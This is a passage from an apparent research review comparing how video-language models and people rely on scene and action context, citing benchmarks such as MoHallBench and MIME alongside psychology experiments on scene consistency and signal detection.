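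Larger models can do better on such questions. EventHallusion asks about events that a setting suggests but the video does not show, and GPT-4o answered 92% of its questions correctly, the best published result listed by Huang and colleagues. The results for UNSCENE's older models are therefore weak evidence of how common these errors are in stronger ones.

### From the object to the action

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, offer a more detailed test, with 11,306 clips that last about eight seconds on average. They tested ten open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find actions that an object suggests, they counted how often actions and objects occur together in Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities at home. For each verb and object, they calculated two quantities:

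P(verb | object) = labelled actions with this verb and object / all labelled actions with this object

PMI = log[P(verb | object) / P(verb)]

The first is the *conditional probability* of the action given the object. Charades has 543 labelled actions involving refrigerators, and 306 of them are of someone opening one, so the probability of opening, given a refrigerator, is 56%. An observer who knows which object someone is using but cannot see the movement should assign the action this probability.

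The second, *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), measures how much of that probability is due to the object. It is an unscaled version of the NPMI that Gairola and colleagues used for pairs of objects. Openings make up about 6% of labelled actions, so knowing that the object is a refrigerator makes an opening about 9.3 times as probable, which gives a PMI of 2.23. "Holding" is common with many objects, so it can have a high conditional probability but a low PMI.

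For the false questions, Chen and colleagues chose actions that did not occur in the clip but had a high conditional probability and a positive PMI. They asked each question twice, once as whether the video showed somebody doing the action and once as whether it showed no one doing it. They averaged the two scores, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

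| Share of the object's labelled actions | Absent actions correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| 5–28% | 57% |
| 28–51% | 55% |
| 51–74% | 25% |
| 74–97% | 23% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 48 absent actions per group, so the small differences within the top and bottom halves of the table mean little. The large drop occurs where the action accounts for more than about half of what people do with the object. Above that point, a model that could not see the movement would usually be right to assume the action in ordinary clips, but the test includes only clips where the action does not happen.

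Asking both questions corrects for a preference for the word "yes", but not for a tendency to confirm any action the question mentions. Chen and colleagues argue that response bias cannot be the main cause of the errors because the errors persist even when a model's answers to the two questions agree. But the answers of a model that confirmed every action would also agree. The drop in the table is better evidence against response bias, since a fixed tendency to confirm actions would affect rare and common ones equally.

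Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem. The options were the real action, a common but absent action with the same object, a random absent action with that object, and "none of these". Qwen3-VL chose the common absent action in 30% of cases and the random one in 9%, and LLaVA-Video chose them in 40% and 11%. But both rates were about 15% for Qwen2-VL, and they were 9% and 8% for Perception-LM. Expectations based on the object strongly affect some models and barely affect others. The table above describes one of the more susceptible models. As on POPE and ORIC, missing labels may also exaggerate the effect.

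All ten models were better at rejecting actions suggested by the room than actions suggested by an object. A room is usually a weaker clue to the action than an object is. Sitting accounts for 97% of labelled actions with chairs, while cooking accounts for 4% of labelled actions in kitchens. As the pairing of room and action became more common, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 66% to 49%, a smaller drop than for objects.

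### Why models invent ordinary actions

Chen and colleagues compared absent actions that all had a high conditional probability, and found that Qwen3-VL was least likely to report those most closely tied to an object. It correctly rejected 67% of the actions with the highest PMI, such as those that people do with few other objects, but only 22% of those with a middling PMI and 30% of those with the lowest. For actions suggested by a room, it rejected 67%, 61% and 42% respectively.

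Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs clearer visual evidence to report a distinctive action than to report "pick up", "put down" or "enter", which fit almost any scene. These three actions are also common throughout the collection, so a model may predict them whatever the object is. The object therefore cannot be the only source of the errors.

Such actions may also have happened without appearing in the footage. Somebody holding a cup must have picked it up, so a model that reports "picking up a cup" may have correctly inferred an earlier action but wrongly reported that the video shows it. A person standing near a door is weaker evidence of "grasping a doorknob".

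### The same surroundings without the action

Another part of MoHallBench comes close to holding context fixed. Chen and colleagues paired clips from the same source video, with nearly identical people, backgrounds and objects. Only one clip in each pair contained a particular action. The models chose between that action, two random actions and "none of these".

Qwen3-VL chose the right action for 98% of the clips that contained it, but it also chose that action for 79% of the clips that did not. Qwen2-VL did so for 93%. The surroundings stayed the same when the movement changed, so these models were mostly recognising the kind of video. The options made the test harder, because the missing action was the only action listed that suited the scene, and a model may be biased against answering "none of these". Some clips may also show the person preparing for the action. But Qwen3-VL answered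 "none of these" for only 20% of the clips without the action, so the change in movement usually made no difference to its answer.

More frames give a model more evidence about movement, but they did not stop it from reporting absent actions. When the researchers raised the number of frames from 2 to 32 in the tests with objects, Qwen3-VL's share of correct multiple-choice answers rose from 28% to 52%, but the share naming the common absent action hardly changed, from 33% to 30%. On the yes-or-no questions, the model became better at confirming real actions, but its accuracy at rejecting absent ones fell from 74% to 48%. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer benefit in their edited clips, where extra frames made InternVL3 follow the person more often and the background less. The person's real action was always one of the options for those clips, so better evidence of it could only help.

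### From the start of an action to its end

One action can strongly suggest the next. In the Charades video dataset, the next labelled action after opening a refrigerator is closing it in 78% of cases. Chen and colleagues cut these expected actions out of the clips and asked models about them. Qwen3-VL correctly rejected the missing action 41% of the time for the least predictable sequences, but 18% of the time for the most predictable ones.

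They then used eleven sports in which the ending is nearly certain, such as diving, the long jump and the javelin. They removed the final stage from the clips, such as the diver entering the water, and asked whether the clip showed it. In one experiment, they tested Qwen3-VL on dives cut at different points.

| Part of the dive shown | Absent water entry correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 80% |
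| First 20% | 54% |
| First 30% | 28% |
| First 40% | 14% |
| First 50% | 6% |
| First 60% | 2% |
| First 70% | 0.5% |

A diver is still in the air 70% of the way through a dive. Across all eleven sports, Qwen3-VL answered correctly for 96% of the complete clips and 14% of those cut before the ending, so its high score on complete clips does not prove that it used the footage of the ending. It could have based nearly all of those answers on the take-off or the run-up.

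Reporting the water entry is a hallucination, but it is not clearly an override, because nothing in the clip contradicts it. A diver in mid-air will almost certainly enter the water. The answer is wrong only because the question is what the video shows, not what happened at the pool, and the model does not distinguish the two.

The wording of the question contributes to some of these errors. Chen and colleagues also asked each model to describe the cut clips, using a prompt that did not mention the ending. Qwen3-VL stated or implied that the ending had happened in 57% of its descriptions. Tarsier2, another of the ten models, did so in only 6%, although it wrongly answered about 70% of the direct questions that suggested the missing ending.

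Larger commercial models also report actions that the footage does not show. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) tested models on 100 videos, each with a segment removed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct order of actions from a list for 70% of the videos, but only 38% of its summaries were limited to the visible actions. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano were 64% and 32%. The gap between the two scores does not measure hallucination, because choosing from a list is easier than writing a summary. In another of the paper's tests, both models noticed an artificial blue tint in one video but found nothing odd about a reversed video of someone pouring water.

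A storyline can also make a model fail to report something that the footage shows. In *NOAH* (2025), researchers inserted clips into unrelated or loosely related videos and checked whether models reported the inserted events or ones that suited the rest of the story. The surrounding story affected the errors of both open and commercial models. This is closer to an override than the unfinished dive, because the inserted clip is direct evidence of an event that the story does not predict. The best score Huang and colleagues list for this test is 67%, by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

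Assuming an ending does more harm when the real one is uncertain, as when a model judges whether a robot has completed a task. *FailBench* (2026) reports that models tend to answer that the task succeeded when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Movement without the object

Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* that video models are poor at understanding mime. Human behaviour is almost the only evidence in mime, so this result suggests that the models do not simply give behaviour priority over everything else.

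To build a test called MIME, researchers recorded two actors in motion-capture suits miming actions such as shooting a basketball, playing the violin and lifting weights. They kept the 86 recordings in which at least two of three researchers could identify the action without being told what it was. Software then transferred the movements to animated characters. MIME applies the fixed-object test to movement by showing exactly the same movement against a blank background, a matching one such as a basketball court, or a mismatched one such as a living room.

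Models and people answered both in their own words and by choosing from four options. Sixty people took part, and three of them judged each version of each clip.

| Background | Gemini 1.5 Flash, four options | Gemini 1.5 Flash, own words | People, four options | People, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 52% | 20% | 99.6% | 90% |
| Matching | 69% | 51% | 98.5% | 89% |
| Mismatched | 37% | 13% | 99.2% | 93% |

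The background made almost no difference to people. A program marked the answers they gave in their own words against the correct label, so some of their apparent errors are probably differences in wording. Gemini's score on the multiple-choice questions fell by 31 percentage points when a mismatched background replaced the matching one, although the movement was identical. The other five models scored 24 to 44 points higher with a matching background than with a blank one. A mismatched background lowered the scores of four of them and slightly raised the score of the fifth.

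The multiple-choice scores overstate how much a matching background helps the model understand the movement. The wrong options were random actions, and the researchers had removed those most similar to the right one, so a basketball court alone would often reveal the answer. For the same reason, the options rarely included a wrong action that fit a mismatched background and could mislead the model. Open-ended answers avoid both problems, and Gemini's score on them still rose from 20% to 51% with a matching background. Its fall from 20% to 13% with a mismatched background is weaker evidence because it amounts to only six of the 86 clips.

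Poor recognition of movement explains much of this reliance. Cho and colleagues asked Gemini to describe what it saw before answering. Against a blank background, 54% of its descriptions of the movement were only partly correct and 16% were completely wrong. In another 13% of cases, it described the movement correctly but named the wrong action, for example mistaking a baseball pitch for bowling. Under the rule for combining cues, a model that sees the movement unclearly should give more weight to the background, so much of this reliance is not override. Mismatched backgrounds did mislead Gemini, however, and the researchers judged that irrelevant scenery had confused it in 24% of its answers. In one case, it reported that a person miming a climb in a concert hall was conducting an orchestra.

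Animation may account for part of the gap between models and people, since models are trained on far more real footage than animation. The six models did almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions about real footage of the same kinds of action, but those videos also showed the equipment, clothes and places that mime leaves out, and some of the videos may have been in the training data. Giving GPT-4o Mini three worked examples raised its multiple-choice score on a blank background from 42% to 74%, so instructions or unfamiliarity explain some of its errors. But the examples did not help it name the action without a list of options, and its score on that task fell from 12% to 9%.

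Despite these results, a person's pose could still mislead a model about an object. A model may be able to use a coarse pose while failing to follow a complex movement. A hand at the ear is visible in a single frame, while telling climbing from conducting may require following both arms over several seconds. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues' handgun detector also received the joint positions from a separate program instead of having to work them out. But the idea that models give priority to human behaviour cannot explain why a picture of a basketball court helped them more than a clear performance of a basketball shot.

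### Results from newer models

The models that Cho and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhou and colleagues report somewhat better results for InternVL3-78B on Mimetics, a collection of real mime footage. The model chose the right action from five options in 67% of the clips, compared with 63% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 47% for CLIP, which saw only one frame. The gain over MIME is hard to interpret because Mimetics uses real people and some of its videos contain helpful props or scenery. The *MimeQA* test also uses real mime videos, which its researchers chose because existing work on social reasoning relies mainly on language.

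*Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (August 2026) tested whether Qwen3-VL could use the gestures people make while talking. The model had to identify which of 16 unfamiliar, artificial objects a speaker was describing. With only video of the gesture, the 4-billion-parameter version was right 6.1% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter version 6.3%, the same as guessing. With only a transcript, the larger version scored 19.1%, and adding the gesture did not improve its score.

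Making the model eight times as large therefore helped it use the words but not the gestures. Gestures that accompany speech can be vague on their own, so this failure is less striking than failing to recognise someone miming a basketball shot.

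## When does context change what people see, and when only what they guess?

The mismatched backgrounds that misled Gemini hardly affected the people who judged the same mimes, but those people could follow the whole movement. When people only glimpse an object, its surroundings strongly affect what they say it is. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why. A kitchen might help someone see a loaf of bread more clearly, or it might only make "bread" a good guess for a blurry oblong.

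In 1975, the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly showed them a single object. They correctly named about 80% of the objects that fitted the scene, such as a loaf of bread, but only about 40% of those that didn't, such as a mailbox or a drum. The mailbox had roughly the same outline as the loaf, so anyone who saw only the outline had good reason to answer "bread".

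In experiments published in 1982, Irving Biederman and two colleagues gave people the name of an object, showed them a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and then asked whether the object had been at a marked place in the drawing. People missed the object more often when it looked wrong for the scene, for example because it seldom appears in such a place, floated in the air or was the wrong size. The researchers concluded that people grasp a scene fast enough for it to affect how they perceive the objects in it.

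Someone who reads "toaster" and then sees a kitchen has a reason to answer "yes" before finding a toaster. A person who leans towards "yes" whenever the named object suits the scene will correctly report more of the objects that fit, without seeing any of them better.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two explanations. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell pictures that contain the object from pictures that do not, whereas response bias is a tendency towards one of the answers. Measuring them takes two rates. The hit rate is the share of present objects that the person reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent objects that the person reports. The usual measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d prime"), is

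d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. Someone who guesses blindly says "yes" equally often whether or not the object is there, so the two terms cancel and d′ is zero.

Suppose a viewer looks for toasters in briefly flashed kitchens and bathrooms, and half of the pictures of each room contain one.

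| Scene | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d′ | d′ with pooled false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 80% | 44% | 68% | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Bathroom | 56% | 20% | 68% | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The viewer finds many more of the toasters in kitchens but also reports many more that are not there. Sensitivity is the same in both rooms, so the whole difference is response bias. If a researcher uses the average false-alarm rate, 32%, for both rooms, as in the last column, the kitchen wrongly seems to double the viewer's sensitivity.

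Under the rule for combining cues, this viewer gets equally good object evidence in both rooms and multiplies it by a likelihood ratio for the room. This makes sense in real life, where toasters are more common in kitchens. In the experiment it looks like a fault only because the researcher has put toasters in half of the bathrooms. A change in sensitivity would mean that the room had altered the object evidence.

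The same viewer would do badly on ORIC, where the present objects are unexpected and the absent ones expected. They would find 56% of the toasters in bathrooms and correctly report no toaster in 56% of the kitchens without one. Their score would fall from 68% to 56% with no loss of sensitivity. Some of the models' drop on ORIC could have the same cause.

### Removing the benefit of guessing

Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson made this objection to Biederman's experiments in 1998. *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* explains that people in those experiments raised more false alarms for objects that fit the scene than for objects that didn't, but Biederman and colleagues pooled the two rates when they calculated sensitivity. This is the error in the last column of the table.

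Hollingworth and Henderson ran four experiments. In the first, they followed Biederman's method and also found an advantage for objects that fit the scene. They then repeated the task but calculated sensitivity with a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of object. In another method, people saw the scene first and then chose which of two objects had been in it. Either both objects suited the scene or neither did, so knowing the type of scene did not help anyone choose. They found no such advantage in the three experiments that controlled for bias.

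According to the *functional isolation model*, people process the scene and the object separately and combine them only when choosing an answer. In this model, context still helps people answer correctly, since an answer based on both sources will be right more often than one based on the object alone, but a kitchen does not make a toaster any easier to see. Three experiments without an advantage are reasonable evidence against a large effect of context on sensitivity, but they cannot exclude a small one.

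### Naming an object after a glimpse

In 2004, Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter avoided the problem of naming the object in advance. They pasted objects into photographs, so that a priest, for instance, stood either in a church or on a football field. Viewers saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and then typed the name of the foreground object. They named objects more accurately when the objects fit the scene, which psychologists call the *scene consistency effect*.

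Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, repeated the experiment in Italian with the original pictures. A mask of scrambled scene fragments followed each picture to stop people from processing it further. Five raters, who saw the object but not its background, decided whether each typed answer was right. They rejected vague answers, such as "person" for a priest.

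Simple visual similarity could have caused the result, because the priest's robes matched the colours of the church and other objects also shared colours or textures with their usual settings. For a second experiment, Munneke and colleagues therefore made all the pictures grey and paired objects of similar shape. A streetlight and a living-room lamp, for example, each appeared in both a street and a living room. In two further experiments, they used cues to draw people's attention to the object and away from the background.

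| Experiment | People | Named correctly in fitting scenes | Named correctly in unfitting scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colour pictures | 12 | 77.4% | 56.0% |
| Grey pictures, similar shapes | 14 | 63.0% | 49.7% |
| A cross marked the object's place beforehand, correctly in two thirds of trials | 18 | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| A red frame surrounded the object in half of the trials | 14 | 56.0% | 48.8% |

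Fitting scenes helped in all four experiments. Shared colour cannot explain the result for the grey pictures, and shared shape is unlikely to. People named 59.6% of objects when the cross was in the right place and 39.4% when it was not, so the cross did direct attention, but the benefit of a fitting scene did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Munneke and colleagues conclude that the effect does not depend on attention to the background, but with only 32 people in the last two experiments combined, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

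None of these controls rules out guessing. If people truly recognised 49.7% of the objects in the grey pictures regardless of the scene, they would reach 63.0% in fitting scenes by correctly guessing about a quarter of the remaining objects from the scene. Pairing similar shapes may make such guesses more successful. A viewer who sees only that the object is some kind of lamp can answer "streetlight" in a street, which will be right only if the scene fits the object.

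Other results agree with the rule for combining cues, under which context should matter more when the object is hard to see. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) found that a fitting scene helped more with objects photographed from an unusual, hard-to-recognise angle than with objects seen from a typical one. Context also helps at the edge of vision, where nearby shapes interfere with one another. *Context mitigates crowding* found that people recognised an object there less well without its surroundings, and that the surroundings alone were as informative as the object alone.

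By contrast, *Face detection in contextual scenes* reports that people detected faces equally well in fitting and unfitting scenes, even when they had seen the empty scene first. They found 95% of the faces, so a fitting scene could not have improved detection much.

An 80-millisecond view followed by a mask gives only weak evidence of what the object is, so most of the naming errors in these experiments are not cases of context overriding direct evidence.

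Brain studies give some support to the idea that a scene affects what people see as well as what they answer. *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) describes earlier research in which degraded pictures of objects produced brain activity resembling that for the original objects only when the scene fitted. In a later study, magnetic stimulation of a brain area that processes scenes interfered with object recognition. People also judge an image to be less noisy when its object and scene belong together. This effect on how the image looks would be hard to explain if people combined scene and object only when choosing a name.

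### A cup in the dishwasher

Spaak, Peelen and de Lange (2020), in *Scene context impairs perception of semantically congruent objects*, found that people were worse at noticing the details of objects that fit the scene, the opposite of what we would expect if a fitting scene made objects easier to see. Their two online experiments, with 300 people, used real photographs with nothing pasted in. One set showed a cup or a toilet roll in either a dishwasher or a toilet roll holder, so every object appeared in both a fitting and an unfitting place.

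In the first experiment, 100 people watched a photograph alternate with a copy missing one object, with a brief blank between the two. They pressed a key when they spotted the change and then clicked on its position. They took an average of 1.63 seconds when the object fitted the scene and 1.51 seconds when it did not. This small difference goes against the usual finding that objects that fit the scene are easier to recognise.

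Reaction times can depend on how ready people are to respond as well as on what they see, so the second experiment measured accuracy. The other 200 people looked at each photograph for 2.5 seconds. Half a second later, they chose which of two objects of the same kind and similar shape, such as two different cups, had been in it. Average accuracy was 61%, against 50% for guessing, and it was 6.2 percentage points lower for objects that fitted the scene than for objects that didn't. Half of all random guesses are right, so if people either remembered the object or guessed at random, they remembered about 12 percentage points fewer of the objects that fitted.

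The two cups suit a dishwasher equally well, so the scene cannot bias the choice between them. People might instead have deliberately searched for the odd object, expecting a question about it. To check this, Spaak and colleagues asked some people about the odd object in only 17% of the scenes that contained one, and others in up to 83%. The disadvantage for fitting objects did not clearly change, so this strategy is unlikely to be the cause.

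Attention is harder to rule out. An odd object may draw the viewer's eye involuntarily, and the experiment did not record eye movements. Spaak and colleagues reason that if an odd object attracts attention, people should do worse on questions about the other objects in the scene. They found no such effect, with a difference of only 0.3 points. But a scene contains many objects, and a few extra glances at one may only slightly reduce the attention each of the others gets.

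The half-second delay also makes the experiment partly a test of memory. People may have seen both cups equally well and then remembered the one in the toilet roll holder better because it was strange.

### Helping with the name, hurting the detail

Naming an object and picking out its details require different information. Suppose a viewer glimpses a white object in a dishwasher. If the glimpse favours a cup over a toilet roll by 2 to 1, and cups are 50 times as common as toilet rolls in dishwashers, the odds of a cup are 100 to 1, almost entirely because of the location. But the location doesn't help the viewer tell which of two white cups it was, so for that they have to rely entirely on the details they saw.

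A fitting scene can do harm if it leads people to take in less detail. A possible explanation for this effect comes from *predictive coding*, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and processes whatever differs from the prediction more fully. On this account, a cup in a dishwasher is easy to predict and needs little further processing, while a cup in a toilet roll holder differs greatly from the prediction and gets a closer look.

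Brain recordings are consistent with extra processing of objects that don't fit their scene. *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context* reports additional processing of these objects' meaning. *Neural oscillations and top-down connectivity are modulated by object-scene congruency* reports slower responses to them and more signalling from higher to lower brain areas. Neither finding shows that people see the objects in more detail, because the extra processing could go into making sense of the scene.

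Markov and Võ's result seems to contradict that of Spaak and colleagues. They used objects that can be in many states, such as a laptop that is more or less open or a glass that is more or less full. People saw a scene, then a brief view of the object in it, and then a mask. They then adjusted a picture of the object, in 20 steps, until it matched what they had seen. As a neutral comparison, Markov and Võ overlaid a fitting scene and an unfitting one.

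In an analysis of 116 people from two of the experiments, errors were about 9% larger in unfitting scenes than in neutral ones, while fitting scenes made no difference. Scene fit explained only about 0.2% of the variation in errors. People's ratings of how well each object suited its scene predicted the errors slightly better, which Markov and Võ attribute to differences in experience. But people gave these ratings after adjusting the picture, so a poor view of the object could have caused both the error and the low rating.

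Viewing time may explain why the two studies found different results. Spaak and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds to look at each scene, long enough to look back at an odd object several times, whereas the object in the other study disappeared quickly. Spaak and colleagues cite a theory by Press and colleagues that perception first favours what is likely and then shifts towards what is surprising. A fitting scene would therefore help people perceive an object at first and hinder them later. Testing this would require the same task with several viewing times, because the two studies also asked about different kinds of detail.

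Whether context changes what people see or only what they guess matters most when trying to correct their mistakes. Telling people that a scene is misleading could help them guess differently, but it could not restore detail they never took in.

### What a hand reveals about an object

Psychologists have studied scenes using many kinds of objects and tasks, and have repeated some of the main experiments with better controls. They have done much less research on how another person's action affects object recognition. Several of the relevant studies measure brain activity, or judgments about something other than the object's identity.

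In *Mu rhythm desynchronization reveals motoric influences of hand action on object recognition*, Kumar, Riddoch and Humphreys (2013) showed people pictures of a hand holding a real or invented object, with a grip that was right or wrong for it. They asked people whether the object was real and recorded their mu rhythm, a brain signal over areas that control movement. The signal weakened more for familiar objects in a suitable grip than in an unsuitable one, and its strength was related to how fast people responded to the suitably gripped objects.

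Kumar and colleagues suggest that a suitable grip makes objects easier to recognise. The evidence is indirect, because a link between brain activity and speed does not show how much time the grip saved. The experiment also does not test whether the wrong grip leads people to name the wrong object, because they can decide that something is a real object without knowing which one it is.

A grip is often a weak clue to what someone is holding. *Human Left Ventral Premotor Cortex Mediates Matching of Hand Posture* used 28 familiar tools that people operate with only four basic hand postures. Twelve need a whole-hand grip, ten need a precise grip like that used to hold a dart, three need a poking finger and three need a flat palm. If all the tools are equally common, seeing a whole-hand grip raises the probability of each of the twelve from 3.6% to 8.3% but doesn't distinguish between them. The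 exact position of the fingers and the movement of the arm can narrow the choice further. For example, a hand wrapped round a banana could equally well be holding a phone, but a raised arm makes a phone call likely.

In *The affordance-matching hypothesis*, Bach, Nicholson and Hudson (2014) propose that people know two things about a familiar object, what it is for and how to handle it, and that thinking of one brings the other to mind. Someone who sees a person with a gun knows that it is for shooting and that shooting involves raising and pointing it. If the person's arm goes up, the movement matches how one handles a gun to shoot, and the observer infers an intention to shoot.

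Most of the evidence that Bach and colleagues review concerns how objects affect people's understanding of actions. For example, children look towards a person's mouth when the person grasps a cup, and towards the ear when the person grasps a telephone. If the link also works in reverse, seeing a hand at the ear should make people think of a telephone, but the children's glances don't show whether it does.

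The hypothesis also suggests why action context might not override a clear view of an object. Bach and colleagues point out that people make almost the same movement when they put a credit card into a cash machine and a ticket into a ticket machine, so an observer has to identify the object to know what the person is doing. On this account, the object often determines what the action means, and an observer who sees someone hold a banana to their ear should take the phone call as a joke.

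The experiments closest to the banana example, by Mudrik and colleagues, used pictures of people playing with either a basketball or a watermelon. According to Markov and Võ's account, viewers reported the number of hands in the action more precisely when the object suited the action. An unexpected object evidently interfered with how viewers took in the action. But the question was about hands, so the result does not show whether anyone mistook the watermelon for a ball.

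Other experiments concern the viewer's own hands. *The effect of grasp compatibility in go/no-go and two-choice tasks* describes one by Tucker and Ellis, in which people squeezed a device to classify objects as natural or manufactured. They responded faster to a screw when the response required finger and thumb, and faster to a hammer when it required the whole hand. *How action influences object perception* (Chan, Peterson and colleagues, 2013) reports experiments with 8 to 14 students each, in which the position of people's hands affected how quickly they judged blurred pictures compared with sharply detailed ones. These results connect vision with movement, but a viewer's own grip is not evidence about what somebody else is holding.

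### Holding a gun and seeing one

The best-known claim of this kind is that holding a gun makes people more likely to think that others are holding one. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole reported this in 2012, but their experiments were small. One had 38 participants and only a 59% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found.

Witt, Parnes and Tenhundfeld (2020), in *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns*, repeated the study with 212 students and could include 182 of them in the analysis. The students looked at pictures of a man in a ski mask who was holding either a gun or a shoe, in as similar a stance as possible. They did this once while holding a toy gun and once while holding a spatula, moving the object up if they saw a gun and down if they saw a shoe.

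The original study had found a change in response bias but not in speed. In the replication, holding the toy gun increased the speed advantage for guns over shoes by 6 milliseconds, and 59% of people showed a difference in that direction. The measure of response bias did not change, and the data favoured no effect on bias by about 7 to 1.

Witt and colleagues also report an effect on accuracy, which is hard to square with the absence of bias. They subtracted the share of correct answers for shoes from the share for guns, and the result was 1.4 percentage points higher when people held the gun. The share of correct answers for shoes is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, so

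correct for guns − correct for shoes = hit rate + false-alarm rate − 100%

This figure rises whenever people answer "gun" more often, which is called response bias. Because half of the pictures showed guns, a rise of 1.4 points means about one extra "gun" answer in a block of 152 pictures. The formula that Witt and colleagues used for bias did not detect this change. Neither measure was very reliable, since a person's score on half of the trials poorly predicted their score on the other half. Only response times were consistent between the two halves.

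Even the difference in response times may not reflect perception. Students always raised the object in their hand to report a gun and lowered it to report a shoe. Raising may feel more natural than lowering when the object is a toy gun, and less so when it is a spatula. Reversing the directions for half of them would have tested this explanation.

In the main experiment, people who had used real guns before showed no effect in their response times, but in a further experiment with a more realistic gun, they showed an average difference of 9.7 milliseconds. Experience with guns therefore does not seem to prevent the effect reliably, though the effect is very small for everyone.

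A larger body of work examines how race affects the same kind of judgment. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* describes an experiment by Keith Payne in which people saw a Black or a White face just before a gun or a tool. They identified guns faster after a Black face, and under time pressure they more often mistook tools for guns. Because the cue is the person's race rather than what the person is doing, this experiment is not evidence about action context either.

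Researchers could test this directly with methods from research on scenes. They could briefly show people pictures of someone playing a clarinet and someone aiming the same clarinet like a rifle, mix in pictures of real rifles held in both poses, and count hits and false alarms separately for each pose. If aiming raised both hits and false alarms but left sensitivity unchanged, the pose would have affected only people's readiness to say "rifle". That readiness would be easier to correct than a loss of sensitivity, for example by asking people who review gun alerts to require stronger evidence before confirming one.

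## How do people and models compare on the same out-of-context images?

Studies usually test people and models on different pictures, so their error rates don't show which relies more on context. A few studies have given both the same material. Most of these vary the scene, and many of the models they tested are older than today's vision-language models.

### Misplaced objects in a virtual home

*When Pigs Fly* (2021) introduced more than 15,000 computer-generated pictures of 36 kinds of household object for this purpose. The team made them with VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished flats. Because the rooms are three-dimensional models, the researchers could move or enlarge an object without the unnatural edges that cutting and pasting leaves. One of the researchers, Karev, describes the experiments in detail in an undergraduate thesis, *Context-Robust Object Recognition via Object Manipulations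 in a Synthetic 3D Environment* (2021).

About 400 people took part in each experiment. A red box marked the object's position for one second, the picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then typed the object's name. Other people, who had unlimited time, had already supplied the acceptable answers, which for a carton of takeaway food included "box", "container" and "Chinese food".

| Condition | Example | How well people did |
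|---|---|---|
| Normal | A remote control on a table | Best |
| Floating | A toothbrush in mid-air | Worse than normal, better than with no context |
| Misplaced | A remote control in the sink | Worse than normal, better than with no context |
| Enlarged | A pie two, three or four times its usual size | Worse the larger the object |
| Floating and misplaced | A mug in mid-air in the wrong room | Worse than with no context |
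| No context | An apple on a speckled grey background | Worse than normal |

People named 71% of the objects correctly on average. They correctly named 66% of those less than two degrees of visual angle across (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length) and 76% of the larger ones. Accuracy was lower in the other conditions than in normal scenes, by an average of 19.5 percentage points for small objects and 10.7 for large ones. The rule for combining cues predicts this larger drop for small objects.

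The result for enlarged objects is more surprising, since a larger object shows more detail and the red box already marked where to look. But an object's size relative to its surroundings is also evidence of what it is. In Karev's example, a coloured ball on a table looks like a sweet, but at a larger size it looks like a beach ball.

Karev suggests that people named objects that were only floating or only misplaced more often than isolated ones because seeing something in a flat, even in an odd position, shows that it is a household item. However, people named objects that were both floating and misplaced less often than isolated ones. Clutter is an unlikely explanation, because the rooms with only one of these oddities were presumably just as cluttered.

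This is evidence that context can override object evidence in people too, because the surroundings made them miss objects they could have named on a plain background. But the evidence is incomplete without the wrong answers they typed. If people typed "soap" for a remote control in the sink, that would suggest the context had overridden what they saw, while an answer unrelated to the room would suggest the strange scene had only distracted them.

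The researchers trained four networks on COCO-Stuff, a collection of real photographs, and tested them on the 16 kinds of object in the computer-generated images that also appear in COCO-Stuff. The best was CRTNet, which the team had designed to weigh an object against its context. It was less accurate than people in every condition, though it came close for large objects. Like people, it did worst when objects were both floating and misplaced. The networks' lower accuracy is not due to context alone, because they were trained on photographs and tested on computer graphics.

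### Objects pasted into other photographs

Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, had already compared people and networks on 2,259 real photographs from COCO. They ran ten experiments with 80 people each, using much the same procedure. In one experiment, they cut out an object and pasted it at the same position in another photograph. A "fitting" photograph contained an object of the same kind, and an "unfitting" one came from a different category.

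Karev later ran the four networks on most of these pictures. The table shows the share of objects named correctly when the object was about four degrees across. The last column shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between photographs where the object fits the scene and those where it doesn't, averaged over four object sizes.

| | Original photograph | Pasted, fitting | Pasted, unfitting | Object alone | Average difference |
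|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | 66.0% | 38.8% | 62.0% | 19.5 |
| CRTNet | 91.5% | 87.3% | 51.1% | 76.6% | 32.8 |
| CATNet | 72.8% | 71.2% | 24.5% | 38.9% | 34.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.1% | 53.2% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 8.9 |
| DenseNet | 67.1% | 62.3% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 3.0 |

The scene affected people less than it affected CRTNet and CATNet, but more than it affected Faster R-CNN and DenseNet. The networks' designs explain much of this difference. CATNet, which Zhang and colleagues built, has one branch for an enlarged crop of the object and another for the whole photograph, and CRTNet also combines these two views. DenseNet received only a crop around the object, with just a few pixels of background. These pictures therefore don't show that networks in general rely on context more than people do.

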